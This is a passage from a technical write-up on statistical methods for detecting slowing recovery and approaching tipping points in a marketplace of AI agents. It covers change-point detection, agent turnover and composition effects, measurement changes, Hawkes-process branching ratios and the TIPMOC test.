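The other family chooses all the cuts together. It minimises the sum of squared deviations from the segment means plus a fixed penalty for each cut. The PELT algorithm finds the exact minimum quickly by discarding positions that can no longer be part of the best solution. Wang, Yu and Rinaldo (2018) proved in *Univariate Mean Change Point Detection* that penalised least squares and wild binary segmentation both come close to the best possible accuracy.

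Break detection also has to account for autocorrelation. *A robust approach for estimating change-points in the mean* (2014) notes that taking prediction errors can produce a spurious second break one reading away from the real one. The paper removes segments that contain a single reading, then suggests subtracting the fitted levels and testing whether the remaining prediction errors are independent and normally distributed. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) tries many values of phi, finds the best set of breaks for each, and keeps the combination with the lowest BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters. This approach doesn't need a quiet stretch at the start.

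Once the operator knows where the breaks are, the pooled regression for version segments can estimate phi. According to Lehnertz's review, analysts who study critical transitions usually work in the opposite order, computing an indicator in rolling windows and then searching the resulting sequence for change points. A jump inside a window distorts that window's estimate of phi before the search begins. The sequence also contains little independent information, because 540-hour windows that start an hour apart share 539 readings and a year contains only 16 windows that don't overlap.

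### How close together breaks can be

There is a limit that no method can overcome. For independent noise with standard deviation sigma, Wang and colleagues show that nobody can reliably place the breaks in a record of n readings if

(jump size)² · (shortest segment length) / sigma² < log(n)

In practice the left side has to exceed a multiple of log(n), which is 9.1 for a year of hourly readings. The table applies the limit to the prediction errors at phi = 0.7, with jumps measured in standard deviations of the backlog. The last column gives the estimate of phi from a 540-hour window with an undetected jump of that size in the middle.

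| Jump | Minimum spacing | CUSUM delay | Estimate if the true phi is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 hours | 105 hours | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 210 hours | 420 hours | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 820 hours | 1,670 hours | 0.70 |

A method that also uses the large first error could shorten each spacing and delay by about ten hours. Isolated jumps too small to find in a 540-hour window barely affect phi, but frequent ones can distort its estimate. If the usual backlog jumped by about 0.7 standard deviations every 50 hours, no method could locate the breaks, because jumps of that size must be at least 105 hours apart to be located. Together, the jumps would raise the estimate of phi to about 0.75.

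A longer history before a break makes the break easier to detect, but only up to a limit. Verzelen and colleagues measure the strength of a break as its size times sqrt(n1 · n2/(n1 + n2)), where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the segments before and after it. If the next break comes 50 hours later, n2 is 50, and the square root cannot exceed sqrt(50) however long the earlier segment is.

Even a detectable break has an uncertain date. Wang and colleagues show that the unavoidable error in the estimated date is of the order of sigma² divided by the squared jump size. In the series of prediction errors, this is about 6 hours for a jump of one standard deviation and 23 hours for a jump of half a standard deviation. The operator can leave those hours out of the segments before and after the break.

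### How resetting hides a gradual decline

All the methods above divide the record into segments that look stable, which can hide a slow decline in stability. If the operator takes a new baseline after each alarm, each baseline comes from a slightly less stable marketplace than the last. ADWIN resets its baseline automatically. Under steady drift it keeps dropping the oldest readings, so the readings left in the window look alike.

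Detectors in software and AI operations often work this way. Fan and colleagues restart their test after each alarm because a network engineer wants to know about the next fault. Chauvin and colleagues compare only neighbouring stretches of readings, which works well for detecting a sudden model swap. Neither procedure is designed to add up many small changes in the same direction.

Suppose phi in the marketplace rises steadily from 0.70 to 0.82 over 90 days, and a detector divides the period into six segments of 360 hours. The segments' average phi values are 0.71, 0.73, 0.75, 0.77, 0.79 and 0.81. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.034, so the difference between neighbouring segments has a standard error of about 0.048. The rise of 0.02 from each segment to the next is too small to distinguish from noise.

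The remedy is to keep the results from every segment and test for a trend across them:

1. For each segment, record the estimate of phi, its standard error, the number of readings n and the date of the midpoint.
2. Correct each estimate for its downward bias, which is larger in shorter segments, by adding about (1 + 3 · phi)/n.
3. Give each segment a weight of 1 divided by its squared standard error.
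4. Fit a weighted straight line of phi against the date.
5. Calculate the standard error of the slope. It is 1/sqrt(Q), where Q is the sum over segments of the weight times the squared distance from the weighted average date.
6. Divide the slope by its standard error. A ratio above 1.645 is significant in a one-sided 5% test.

In the example, the slope is 0.02 per segment, 2.4 times its standard error of 0.0082. Chance errors in the six estimates would raise or lower this ratio, but the test would detect a slope of this size about four times in five.

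The operator can also run a CUSUM for phi that always uses the original value of 0.7 as its reference, whatever the other detectors report. Small rises then accumulate in W from one segment to the next. Neither check shows whether the updates or an approaching tipping point caused the rise.

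## Separating a change in who is present from a change in stability

Phi can also rise across segments because slow agents have joined and quick ones have left. This is a composition effect, a change in an aggregate statistic caused by a change in who is present rather than in how any member behaves. *PLATO* (2026) distinguishes "agent openness", in which agents join or leave, from "frame openness", in which an agent's own goals or abilities change. The total backlog combines the effects of both.

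### How a change of mix moves phi

Suppose each group of agents has its own queue, and the groups' backlogs fluctuate independently. Let V_g be the variance of group g's backlog and phi_g its lag-1 autocorrelation. The variance of the total backlog is the sum of the V_g. The covariance between neighbouring readings of the total is the sum of phi_g · V_g, so

phi = sum(phi_g · V_g) / sum(V_g)

The aggregate phi is therefore the average of the groups' phi values, weighted by each group's share of the variance. For example, if a quick group has a phi of 0.5 and a slow group has a phi of 0.9, raising the slow group's share of the variance from 25% to 75% raises the aggregate from 0.6 to 0.8, even though no agent has changed.

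Slow agents have a disproportionately large effect because old shocks accumulate in their queues. If every agent receives hourly shocks of the same size, the variance of a slow agent's backlog is 3.9 times that of a quick agent's.

| Slow agents per 1,000 | Their share of variance | Aggregate phi | Autocorrelation after 10 hours | The same for a single system with that phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
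| 78 | 25% | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 202 | 50% | 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 432 | 75% | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Replacing 230 quick agents with slow ones can raise the marketplace's lag-one autocorrelation from 0.7 to 0.8. The total variance rises by 42%, just as it would if recovery had slowed, so variance can't be used to distinguish the two causes. Autocorrelation at longer lags is more useful because, in a mixed population, the quick group's fluctuations die out within a few hours while the slow group's remain. But with 540 readings, the standard error at a ten-hour lag is about 0.1, so a single window gives only weak evidence.

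In a 1980 paper, reprinted as *Long Memory Relationships and the Aggregation of Dynamic Models* (2010), the economist Clive Granger added up many series that each follow the phi model, with values of phi drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. He showed that the total can have long memory, meaning that its autocorrelation falls as a power of the lag rather than exponentially. *On Long Memory Origins and Forecast Horizons* (2017) gives the memory parameter as d = 1 − q/2, where a smaller q puts more of the series close to phi = 1. The autocorrelation at a long lag k then falls roughly as k^(2d − 1).

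For example, suppose q is 1.5 and the share of agents with a phi above x is (1 − x)^1.5. Of 1,000 agents, about 32 have a phi above 0.9 and one has a phi above 0.99. The average agent's phi is 0.4, but the total's phi is 0.6. The total's autocorrelation is still 0.14 after a day, and at long lags it halves each time the lag quadruples. A single system with a phi of 0.6 would have almost no autocorrelation left after a day.

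Such a total can wander for weeks in a way that looks like a trend or a series of breaks, even though every agent behaves as before. The standard error formula from the first section understates the error here because it assumes a single phi. If autocorrelation persists at long lags, an operator should set alarm thresholds by simulating a mixture of groups with different values of phi.

### When the new mix really is less stable

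In the calculation above, the groups do not interact, so changing the mix leaves each group as far from its tipping point as before. When groups do interact, a new mix can make the whole system less stable.

Go back to a single backlog that all agents share. Ordinary agents alone would give a phi of 0.7. Suppose some newcomers respond to delays by submitting their unfilled orders again, and that a marketplace made up only of such agents would see its backlog grow by 20% an hour. If the effects add up in proportion to numbers, then

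phi = 0.7 + 0.5 · s

where s is the newcomers' share. Phi reaches 0.8 when they make up 20% of the population. At 60% it reaches 1, and the backlog no longer recovers. No agent has changed its rules here either, but the marketplace has passed a bifurcation, and an operator who "corrected" phi for the change in composition would have removed the warning.

Control theorists find the same thing in networks of simple agents. *Consensus Tracking of Perturbed Open Multi-Agent Systems with Repelling Antagonistic Interactions* (2025) describes networks where arriving agents can bring hostile interactions. The network becomes unstable when hostile interactions dominate cooperative ones, however well connected the network is.

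There is some evidence for language models too. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested three models in three social dilemmas, with populations of up to hundreds of agents. It concludes that a model with good scores on individual tests may still come up with strategies that undermine cooperation in a large population. The direction of the effect is hard to predict. In the rule-based simulations of *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), all-altruistic populations did best in a harsh environment, while an even mix of altruistic and selfish agents did better in a rich one. When the agents were small language models, altruistic groups sometimes harvested too little and starved.

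### Turnover as a disturbance

The theory of open multi-agent systems treats each arrival or departure as a disturbance to the population. *Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Hendrickx and Martin, 2017) studies a simple case in which each agent holds a number. At each step, two randomly chosen agents usually both take the average of their numbers. With probability p, a newcomer instead replaces a randomly chosen agent and brings a random number with variance sigma².

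The disagreement (the variance across agents) shrinks to zero unless newcomers arrive, in which case it settles near p · sigma² in a large population, where p is the share of steps that are replacements. Raising p from 5% to 10% doubles the disagreement, even though the agents average just as they did before. The speed at which disagreement returns to its usual level hardly depends on p, so more turnover affects this statistic as larger shocks would, rather than as slower recovery would.

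The population's mean stays the same when two agents average their numbers, so only replacements move it. With n agents, a share 1 − p/n of any deviation in the mean remains after each step. With 25 agents, a deviation takes about 350 steps to halve if p is 5% and about 690 if p is 2.5%. An operator tracking the mean's lag-1 autocorrelation would see it rise because fewer agents were leaving.

*Stability of Open Multi-Agent Systems and Applications to Dynamic Consensus* (Franceschelli and Frasca, 2019) proves that a population stays near its moving equilibrium if four conditions hold. It measures distance as a root mean square over all the agents present.

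1. If nobody joined or left, each step would shrink the distance between any two states to at most gamma times its size, with gamma below 1.
2. The equilibrium moves by at most B per step.
3. Newcomers start close enough to equilibrium to add at most H to the distance.
4. The population keeps at least a share beta² of its size from one step to the next, and beta is larger than gamma.

Deviations that start small enough then stay within any range larger than

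R = (B + H) / (1 − gamma/beta)

With a steady population, beta is 1, and R is 3.3 · (B + H) if gamma is 0.7 and 5 · (B + H) if gamma is 0.8. The same turnover could therefore push the slower marketplace 50% further from equilibrium. The theorem also allows the slower marketplace to lose only up to 36% of its agents in one step, compared with 51% for the quicker one. Departures matter because the agents closest to equilibrium may be the ones that leave.

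R is a conservative bound. Franceschelli and Frasca simulated a network that began with 200 agents tracking the average of input signals between 0 and 1. The theorem gave a radius of about 17, many times the range of the signals. R can show that turnover won't make deviations grow without limit, but it would be too large to be useful as an alarm level.

*Stability of Open Multi-agent Systems over Dynamic Signed Digraphs* (Sekercioglu, Fontan and Dimarogonas, 2026) restates a related condition from earlier work that limits how often changes may come. If deviations decay at a rate alpha between changes, and one change can multiply them by up to Omega, an average gap of at least ln(Omega)/alpha between changes is enough for stability. If a change can at most double a deviation, that gap is 1.9 hours at phi = 0.7 and 3.1 hours at phi = 0.8.

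The log-probability study implied one model change every 102 hours, so the marketplace would satisfy the condition even with fifty times as many changes. A population can thus be stable even when it changes too fast for anyone to estimate its stability. The condition assumes that every mix the population passes through is stable by itself. *Stability of Multi-Dimensional Switched Systems with an Application to Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) extends the theory to populations that pass through unstable mixes, provided they spend only a short time in them.

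Turnover also limits what the agents can know about one another. Monnoyer de Galland and Hendrickx (2020), in *Fundamental Performance Limitations for Average Consensus in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, consider N agents that each try to estimate the population's current average. They assume very favourable conditions, in which every update tells an agent everything about all the others. Even so, in the long run no algorithm can have a mean squared error below

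((N − 1)/N²) · sigma² / (1 + u/2)

where u is the average number of updates an agent receives during its stay. Ten updates per stay leave at least a sixth of the error the agents had at the start, and cutting it to a hundredth takes 198. An operator who polls the agents from outside faces much the same limit, since some of the agents in the last poll have already gone.

### Following a matched cohort

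The simplest remedy for composition effects is to compute phi only for the cohort of agents present throughout both windows. This requires a backlog for each agent, which the marketplace can reconstruct if every order records the agent responsible for it. If phi rises for the total but not for the cohort, the change in mix is the likely cause. If phi also rises for the cohort, either its members have slowed down or newcomers are disrupting them, and both are real losses of stability.

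At the turnover rates of the coding agents described earlier, at least 850 of 1,000 agents would remain after two windows, but at Moltbook's rates there would be almost no cohort left to follow.

Selective exit is a bigger problem, because it can hide the decline the operator is looking for. Suppose all agents start with a phi of 0.7, and a fifth of them slow down, raising their phi to 0.95. With shocks of equal size and separate queues, the total's phi rises to 0.84. If the owners then switch off those agents, the matched cohort contains only the other four-fifths, whose phi is 0.7 in both windows. The operator should therefore keep the records of agents that leave, and compare their last weeks with the same weeks for agents that stayed.

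Even when agents leave at random, those who remain differ from the newcomers. In a simulation by Hendrickx and Martin, departing agents held more moderate numbers than arriving ones because they had had time to average with others. The theory offers little help with selective exit. *Evolution of Descriptors in Open Multi-Agent Systems for Gossip Interactions and Beyond* (Monnoyer de Galland, Martin and colleagues, 2026) still assumes that every agent is equally likely to leave, and mentions adversarial departures only as another possible definition.

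### Reweighting to a fixed mix

Reweighting uses all the agents. The operator sorts them into groups, for instance by model, estimates phi for each group in each window, and averages the estimates with the weights from the first window. In the two-group example, the result stays at 0.6 no matter how many slow agents arrive.

This works only if the groups capture the differences that affect phi. If the operator sorts by model but the slow agents are slow because of their prompts, an influx of them raises phi within a group and looks like a loss of stability. A new model is also a problem because it has no weight in the first window. The operator can give it the weight of the model it replaced, but then any difference between the two counts as a change within the group.

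Reweighting also misleads when agents interact. In the resubmission example, a fixed mix with no newcomers always has a phi of 0.7. That value is correct for the fixed mix, but the marketplace no longer has that mix.

### Splitting the change into two parts

The operator may want to know how much of a rise comes from each source. Write w_g for a group's share of the variance. The change in aggregate phi splits exactly into

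sum(average w_g · change in phi_g) + sum(average phi_g · change in w_g)

where each average is over the two windows. The first sum is the within-group part and the second is the between-group part. Suppose the slow group's share of the variance grows from 50% to 65%, while phi rises from 0.5 to 0.52 in the quick group and from 0.9 to 0.92 in the slow one. The aggregate goes from 0.70 to 0.78. The within-group part is 0.02 and the between-group part is 0.06.

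The formula can misattribute a loss of stability to composition, because a group's share of the variance depends on its phi. Suppose the two groups again start at 0.5 and 0.9 with equal shares, and the slow group's phi rises to 0.95 while nobody joins or leaves. The variance of its backlog nearly doubles, and its share goes from 50% to 66%. The aggregate rises by 0.097, but the formula assigns only 0.029 of that to the within-group part and the other 70% to composition.

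To avoid this, the operator can recompute the aggregate with the new numbers of agents and the new shock sizes but the old values of phi, using V_g = sigma_g²/(1 − phi_g²) for each group's variance. The recomputed aggregate minus the old one is the composition part, and the rest of the rise comes from changes in phi. In the last example, this correctly gives a composition part of zero. This kind of split doesn't work if the groups interact, because the arrival of one group can change the phi of another.

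### Linking short cohorts

When few agents stay long enough for a matched cohort, the operator can borrow a method from price statistics. Shops constantly replace old products, so statisticians can compare the prices of goods on sale in two neighbouring months and then link the monthly changes into one index. For the marketplace the steps would be:

1. For each pair of neighbouring weeks, select the agents present throughout both.
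2. Estimate their phi in each week and take the difference.
3. Add the differences, one after another, to the starting value.

A week has only 168 hourly readings. If the operator adds the cohort's queues into one series, the difference between two weekly estimates of phi has a standard error of 0.078 at phi = 0.7. Estimating phi separately at each endpoint and averaging the results is better. If the shocks at any two endpoints have a correlation of rho, N endpoints give about as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1) · rho²) independent series. With 100 endpoints and a rho of 0.3, this is about ten independent series, and the standard error falls to 0.025.

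Errors and biases both build up along the chain. If owners remove agents as soon as they slow down, every link leaves out the decline. The opposite error arises if agents slow down with age, perhaps because their memory files grow. Suppose each agent's phi rises by 0.01 a week and fresh agents keep replacing old ones, so that the population as a whole stays the same. The linked index would still rise by 0.01 a week, going from 0.7 to 1 in 30 weeks even though the marketplace had not changed. The operator can catch this by comparing the index with the plain aggregate, which would stay flat.

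### When the instruments change

Averaging phi over many endpoints has a weakness that also appears in satellite records of vegetation. These records combine several satellites that enter and leave service over the decades, so the mix of instruments changes. Smith, Zotta and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of resilience estimation based on multi-instrument time series*, simulated vegetation whose resilience never changed. They added measurement noise for five satellites of differing quality, averaged whichever satellites were in service each day, and computed lag-1 autocorrelation and variance in five-year windows. Both indicators still changed over time.

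The two indicators moved in opposite directions because extra measurement noise raises the variance and lowers the autocorrelation. The same would happen in the marketplace. Suppose the true phi is 0.8, but random counting errors add a seventh to the variance of the backlog. The measured phi is then 0.7. If the operator fixes the counting, the measured phi jumps to 0.8, which looks like a warning of instability, but the variance falls by an eighth. A real rise in phi from 0.7 to 0.8 would have increased the variance by 42%.

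The size of the bias depended heavily on how the researchers combined the 1,000 simulated series. When they computed the indicators for each series and then took the median across series, the false changes dominated even with fairly precise instruments, because the series' own fluctuations cancelled out while the instrument changes, which all the series shared, remained. The bias was much weaker when they combined the series before computing the indicators. The global medians from a real record of vegetation optical depth, a microwave measure of plant cover, resembled the simulated ones. Smith and colleagues conclude that worldwide averages of such indicators are likely to be biased, while results for individual locations, where variance and autocorrelation mostly rise and fall together, are more reliable.

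Averaging phi over endpoints gives a much more precise estimate, but it also magnifies any change in how the marketplace counts orders. Checking that variance and phi move together helps to rule out a change in counting, though not an influx of slow agents, which raises both.

The check is also weaker when analysts convert the variance into a recovery rate before comparing it with the autocorrelation. *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* (Liu, Morr and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rate is computed partly from the autocorrelation, so the two tend to agree whatever the system does. Gaps in the data weaken the agreement, because one missing reading removes two pairs from the autocorrelation but only one value from the variance.

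Smith and colleagues recommend records from a single instrument where they exist, but these are often short. In *Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data reveals loss of Amazon rainforest resilience* (2023), a three-year window held 36 readings and gave noisier indicators than a five-year one, although the overall result was almost the same. The marketplace operator has an easier option, which is to keep the old counting method running alongside the new one for at least one full window.

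## Telling the effect of an update from a gradual approach to a tipping point

Suppose that the counting method and the mix of agents' owners have stayed the same, and phi still rises around the time that many agents switch to a new model. The operator then has to decide between four explanations:

- The update shifted the usual backlog or the size of the hourly shocks, and the marketplace still recovers from surges as quickly as before.
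- The update slowed recovery in one step, and phi will stay at its new value.
- Stability is eroding gradually, for instance because the load is growing, and the update is a coincidence.
- The update carried the marketplace past its tipping point at once, so there was no slowing to observe beforehand.

The answer matters because a rollback would undo the harm from a slow new model but would do nothing about a growing load.

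### How a jump in the backlog imitates slowing

Let an update move the usual backlog by J standard deviations, and let f be the share of the window that comes after it. If the operator subtracts only the overall mean of the window, the gap between the two levels adds f(1 − f) · J² to the variance, measured in units of the true variance. It adds practically the same amount to the covariance between neighbouring hours, because all but one pair of neighbours lie on the same side of the jump. The measured phi is therefore

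(phi + f(1 − f) · J²) / (1 + f(1 − f) · J²)

A jump of two standard deviations halfway through the window makes f(1 − f) · J² equal to 1. The variance doubles and the measured phi rises to 1.7/2, or 0.85, although the true phi is still 0.7.

Comparing the two indicators doesn't reveal the error. If slower recovery had doubled the variance, phi would have risen to 0.86, so the sizes of the two rises are also consistent with that explanation. Because J is squared, an update that cuts the usual backlog by two standard deviations gives the same false warning as one that raises it by the same amount.

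A smooth change of level can have a similar effect. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, simulated twelve curves of growth and decay, each with two kinds of noise. None of the curves had a tipping point, yet standard deviation and autocorrelation both rose in 11 of the 24 combinations. Removing the trend eliminated every false signal, even when it was done by fitting only a straight line within each window.

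Subtracting a straight line works less well for an abrupt jump. It removes three quarters of the extra variance when the jump is in the middle of the window, and less when the jump is near either end. After a jump of two standard deviations, the measured phi can still reach 0.775 with the line removed. The pooled regression for version segments works better, bringing the estimate back to about 0.7.

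A change in the noise is easier to recognise, because it raises the variance but not phi.

### How a rolling window turns a step into a ramp

As a rolling window moves past an update, it takes in the new data one hour at a time. The table shows this for a 540-hour window after two updates. One raises the usual backlog by two standard deviations, and the other raises the true phi from 0.7 to 0.8.

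| Hours since the update | Measured phi after the jump in the backlog | Measured phi after the step in phi |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 54 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 135 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 270 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 405 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 540 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 700 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The jump in the backlog produces a hump in the indicator that disappears once the last reading from before the jump has left the window. The step in phi is over within an hour of the update, but it produces a nearly straight ramp. An operator who looks at the chart two weeks later sees an indicator that has climbed the whole time, as it would on the way to a tipping point.

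A ramp caused by a single step always lasts as long as the window, so the operator can easily check for one by repeating the analysis with a 270-hour window. Such a ramp shrinks to 270 hours, while a gradual decline takes as long as before. The check works only if the change is fairly large, because the standard error of phi in the shorter window is 0.043.

### Breaks that pass for unit roots

Economists met this problem in its most extreme form. A series with phi equal to 1 has a unit root, so shocks to it never fade. If national output has a unit root, a recession lowers it permanently. Standard tests had found unit roots in most of a well-known set of American economic series.

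*The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that when a series fluctuates around a trend that breaks once, these tests fail to reject a unit root even though the fluctuations fade, and unlimited data wouldn't help. The formula for the measured phi suggests why. It doesn't contain the number of readings, so a longer record with the same jump in the same relative position gives the same wrong value. If the slope of the trend changes instead of its level, the gap between the old and new trends keeps widening, and the measured phi approaches 1.

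When Perron allowed for a drop in level at the crash of 1929, he could reject a unit root in 11 of the 14 series. Campos, Ericsson and Hendry take it as established in *Cointegration Tests in the Presence of Structural Breaks* that breaks can make a series appear to have a unit root.

Perron treated 1929 and 1973 as outside events whose dates he could fix in advance. *Further Evidence on the Great Crash* (1990) disputes this because he knew the data when he picked the dates. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* searched for the break date in the postwar output of seven countries and allowed for the search in its tests. It could not reject a unit root for five of the seven, including the United States.

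The marketplace operator is in a better position than Perron if the break date comes from a deployment log. If the operator found the date by searching the backlog record, some break will always appear to fit, so the evidence for it has to be stronger.

### Hawkes processes and the branching ratio

Financial researchers have had a similar argument about whether markets operate permanently at a tipping point. It concerns the Hawkes process, a model of events that trigger further events. If lambda(t) is the expected number of events per hour at time t, then

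lambda(t) = mu + n · (sum of h(t − t_i) over all earlier events i)

Here mu is the background rate of events that come from outside, and t_i is the time of event i. The function h describes how triggered events are distributed over the following hours, and it integrates to 1. The branching ratio n is the average number of events that each event directly triggers. In the marketplace, an event could be an order that prompts other agents to place orders.

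Each outside event leads to an average of n events directly, n² through those, and so on. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of futures market data, gives the expected total, including the original event, as 1/(1 − n). That is 3.3 events at n = 0.7 and 25 at n = 0.96. Above the critical value of n = 1, activity grows exponentially.

The branching ratio n is closely related to phi. If the triggering effect of an event fades exponentially at rate beta, a deviation in the overall level of activity fades at the slower rate beta · (1 − n). As n approaches 1, the rate of recovery approaches zero.

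### The dispute over critical markets

The argument began when Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud reported in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013) that a Hawkes process with n = 1 was a good fit for price changes in futures on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. According to the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), fits to real financial data often give values of n near 1.

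Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that changing background activity could produce the same result. The number of price changes per day typically varied by a factor of two to five within a two-month stretch. They simulated trading days in which all events were independent (n = 0), giving each day the average rate of a real one. They then joined the days and fitted a Hawkes process to successive two-month stretches. The estimates of n hovered around 1 for most of 1998 to 2012.

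Smaller changes also had large effects. Joining two series that both had n = 0.5 but whose background rates differed by 40% gave an estimate of 0.9. Joining a series with n = 0.5 to one with n = 0.3 gave 0.8, which is higher than either. Triggering is the only part of the model that can account for a busy period after a quiet one, so the difference between the periods is counted as triggering. The usual test of fit, which checks whether the events look random once the fitted rate is accounted for, did not reveal the error.

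The way an exchange records events can also distort the estimate. Filimonov and Sornette grouped simulated events into one-second batches, then scattered each batch within a single millisecond, as an analyst might do to separate identical timestamps. The estimate was about 0.86 whether the true value was 0.5 or 0.

The other side answered with a simpler estimator. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, count the events in successive windows of equal length and compute

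n ≈ 1 − sqrt(mean count / variance of the counts)

For independent events at a constant rate, the variance equals the mean and the estimate is 0. Triggering makes events cluster, which raises the variance.

With 30-second windows, the estimate rose over the years, as Filimonov and Sornette had found with another method. Hardiman and Bouchaud argued that the market had simply become faster, so that 30 seconds covered more reactions. When they halved the window every 18 months to match, the estimate stayed constant, and with longer windows it approached 1. They concluded that the best-fitting Hawkes process is critical, and that high-frequency trading had not made the market significantly more reflexive.

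Their point about speed also applies to AI agents. If a new model reacts twice as fast, a fixed window captures more of the orders triggered by earlier ones, so the estimate rises even if each order still prompts the same number of further orders.

But the estimator doesn't remove the original objection. Suppose the marketplace receives 100 independent orders an hour in one week and 150 in the next, with no triggering at all. Hourly counts have a mean of 125 and a variance of 750, which gives n ≈ 0.59. Daily counts of the same orders give 0.91. Hardiman and Bouchaud's constant estimate could also arise without triggering. Their shrinking windows held roughly the same number of events each year, and such windows give a constant estimate if a market has no triggering and its activity varies by the same percentage every year.

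A fitted n near 1 is weak evidence that a market is critical, though the simulations don't prove that real markets are far from critical. Hardiman and Bouchaud say their conclusion holds only if Hawkes processes describe markets exactly, and that the true dynamics may well be more complicated.

### Brief episodes above the critical value

*Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, October 2026) offers a third explanation, in which n can exceed 1 for a while without producing infinitely many events. Activity grows at the rate beta · (n − 1) until something brings n down again. Fitting a constant n to the whole record then gives a value just below 1.

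The simulated records were 40 memory times long, where one memory time is the average delay between an event and the events it triggers. The branching ratio was 0.65 except during an episode of eight memory times, when it was 1.35. Its average over time was 0.79, but fits that assumed a constant ratio gave a median estimate of 0.96, because the episode produced many more events per hour than the quiet periods and so dominated the fit. In 86% of the records, a test could not rule out a branching ratio of 1 or more.

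To find such episodes, Sornette estimates the probability that each event came from outside or from each particular earlier event. He uses these probabilities to calculate n, the expected number of triggered events per triggering event, in each period, and searches for the start and end dates that fit best. The method found the episode in 78% of 200 simulated records. When n stayed at 0.65 and the background rate rose fivefold instead, it wrongly reported an episode with n above 1 in 2.5% of records. Adding a temporary rise in the background rate as a rival explanation cut these false reports to 0.5% of records, but it also reduced the share of real episodes found to 71%.

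Some things can't be identified from a single record:

- **Weak or short episodes.** For an even chance of detection, an episode with n = 1.05 must contain about 2,000 triggering events. At n = 1.35, about 56 are enough.
- **Rapid changes in the background.** If the outside rate varies as quickly as events trigger one another, it can produce the same burst as a rise in n.
- **The size of n when the memory time is unknown.** A short record reveals how fast activity grew, and so whether n was above 1, but not by how much. Assuming a memory twice as long as the true one raised false alarms during outside surges from 4% to 34%.

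A constant fit can also err in the other direction. For the 2015 MERS outbreak in South Korea, it gave n = 1.77, which would mean the outbreak was still growing. Sornette's method put n at 3.9 for patients who fell ill between 17 and 27 May, and at about 0.05 for those who fell ill later.

He did not reanalyse any market data, so brief episodes are only a possible reason for the values near 1 in finance. The simulations are directly relevant to an operator who rolls back a bad update after two days. A fit to the whole month could make the marketplace look permanently close to its tipping point, when it was past that point for two days and healthy for the rest.

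### Counting triggered events directly

Much of this dispute arises because market data don't record which event triggered which, whereas social network data often do. On Moltbook, every reply to a comment is linked to the comment it answers. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) found an average of 0.13 direct replies per comment among 223,316 comments from the network's first week, far below the critical value. This is a low estimate of triggering, because an agent can also react to a comment by writing a new post elsewhere.

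A later study shows how an indirect sign of criticality can mislead even in this network. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) examined more than 19 million comments from eight months. The depth of a discussion multiplied by its width grew in proportion to its size, as it would in a critical branching process. In such a process, depth and width should each grow with the square root of size, but here width grew slightly faster than size and depth hardly grew at all.

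The number of agents active each week also fell by more than a factor of ten from a peak of about 124,000. A Hawkes process with a constant background rate would probably attribute much of the early burst to events triggering one another. If the marketplace operator can make agents record which message or order prompted each new order, counting those recorded links is safer than inferring them from a fitted model.

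### An update that passes the threshold at once

In the previous section's example, some agents resubmit unfilled orders, and phi = 0.7 + 0.5 · s, where s is their share of the population. If a provider's redirect turns 70% of the agents into resubmitters within an hour, phi jumps from 0.7 to 1.05. An excess of 100 orders then grows to 322 after a day and about 1,040 after two.

No stability indicator could have given a warning, because the old marketplace was stable. The rolling window is also slow to react afterwards, since a day after the redirect 516 of its 540 readings still come from the old population. After every large update, the operator should have a rollback ready and watch the backlog for steady exponential growth starting in the hour of the update, although a surge in outside orders can look similar at first.

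### Comparing step and gradual models

A gradual approach to a tipping point should have a recognisable shape. Near a fold, the variance grows in inverse proportion to the square root of the remaining distance, so it rises faster and faster. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, turns this into a test called TIPMOC:

1. As a condition u, such as the load, slowly changes, estimate the variance V at each value of u from 100 readings.
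2. Once there are eight estimates, fit a straight line and a power law, V = a · (u_c − u)^(−gamma) + b. The value u_c, where the curve becomes infinite, is the predicted tipping point.
3. Compare the two fits using AICc, a score that penalises extra parameters. Repeat this with each new estimate.
4. Raise an alarm if the power law is better by at least 10 points three times in a row.

In simulations of systems with a tipping point, TIPMOC raised an alarm beforehand in 93% to 100% of runs. It raised none in 100 runs of a system without a tipping point whose variance grew linearly. Kendall's tau, the usual measure of a trend, was higher on average in that system (0.87) than in one approaching a fold bifurcation (0.78). TIPMOC was less reliable at predicting where the tipping point would occur. Depending on the system, between 21% and 91% of its predictions were off by no more than 10% of the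 distance from the starting value to the tipping point.

Masuda did not test the method on real data. His simulations used up to 50 variance estimates. If each estimate needed 100 hourly readings, the marketplace would take 208 days to produce 50. At the rate from the log-probability study, about 49 model changes would happen in that time.

TIPMOC's candidate models also don't include a step. Suppose the variance has been flat for 37 estimates, each based on 100 independent readings, and an update then doubles it. A rough calculation shows that a power law, which can stay flat and then turn sharply upward, beats the straight line by more than 10 points for the next three estimates. TIPMOC would therefore signal a tipping point even though the new model might only be trading in larger bursts.

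The operator can fix this by adding a third candidate, a step model with one constant variance before the update and another after it. If the date of the update is in the log, the step model has no more parameters than the straight line. The step and the power law look alike just after the update, but they soon diverge because the power law keeps accelerating while the step stays flat.

The same comparison is possible for phi, but it needs a lot of data. A straight line can reproduce three quarters of the variation in a step halfway through the record, which leaves only a quarter to distinguish a sudden change from a steady one. Detecting a rise from 0.7 to 0.8 takes 45 days, so determining whether the rise was sudden or steady takes four times as long, or about six months.

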